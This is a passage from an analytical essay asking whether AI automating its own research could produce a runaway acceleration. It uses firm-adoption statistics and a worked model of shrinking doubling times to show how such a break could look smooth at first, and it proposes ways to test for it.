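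The effect is still small partly because most US firms do not yet use AI. The share that do rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. If the firms that use AI are of typical size and have become 5 percent more productive, productivity across the economy has risen by about 1.1 percent. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

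These figures fit the view that AI spreads like earlier technologies. Like Nordhaus's tests, they are much weaker evidence for or against the narrow claim, because a feedback loop in AI research could start inside a few companies.

### How a break can look smooth

If AI takes over research gradually, the feedback also strengthens gradually, and the growth curve has no kink where the feedback becomes strong enough to run away. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI takes 12 months. Suppose also that the growth exponent r is 0.7 for the next doubling and rises by 0.1 with each later one, as AI does more of the work.

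r passes 1, the threshold for a runaway, in the middle of the first eight doublings, just when they are slowest. These doublings take between 12 and 18 months each, or about ten years altogether. They form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so an observer might reasonably conclude that growth was continuing as usual. If r keeps rising, the next four doublings take about 9, 6, 4 and 3 months.

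Yudkowsky has described his forecast as roughly business as usual until a sharp change near the end, and he accepts that extrapolating trends in a straight line is sensible in the short run. He could therefore expect the same benchmark scores as Karpathy next year and still disagree with him about the next twenty years.

The time between generations of AI models is more informative about a break with earlier acceleration than the height of the curve. Ord showed that growth heads for infinity only if this time falls rapidly towards zero. A steady interval of several months would therefore rule out this most extreme kind of break, though each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last.

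The most direct test would be to keep the number of human researchers and the supply of chips constant while AI does more of the work. If AI is an ordinary tool, progress should slow as the remaining ideas get harder to find, whereas it should speed up if AI can drive its own improvement. AI companies have no obvious reason to stop hiring and buying chips for a few years, but one could run a smaller version of the test by giving a research team a fixed staff and computing budget and upgrading only its AI.
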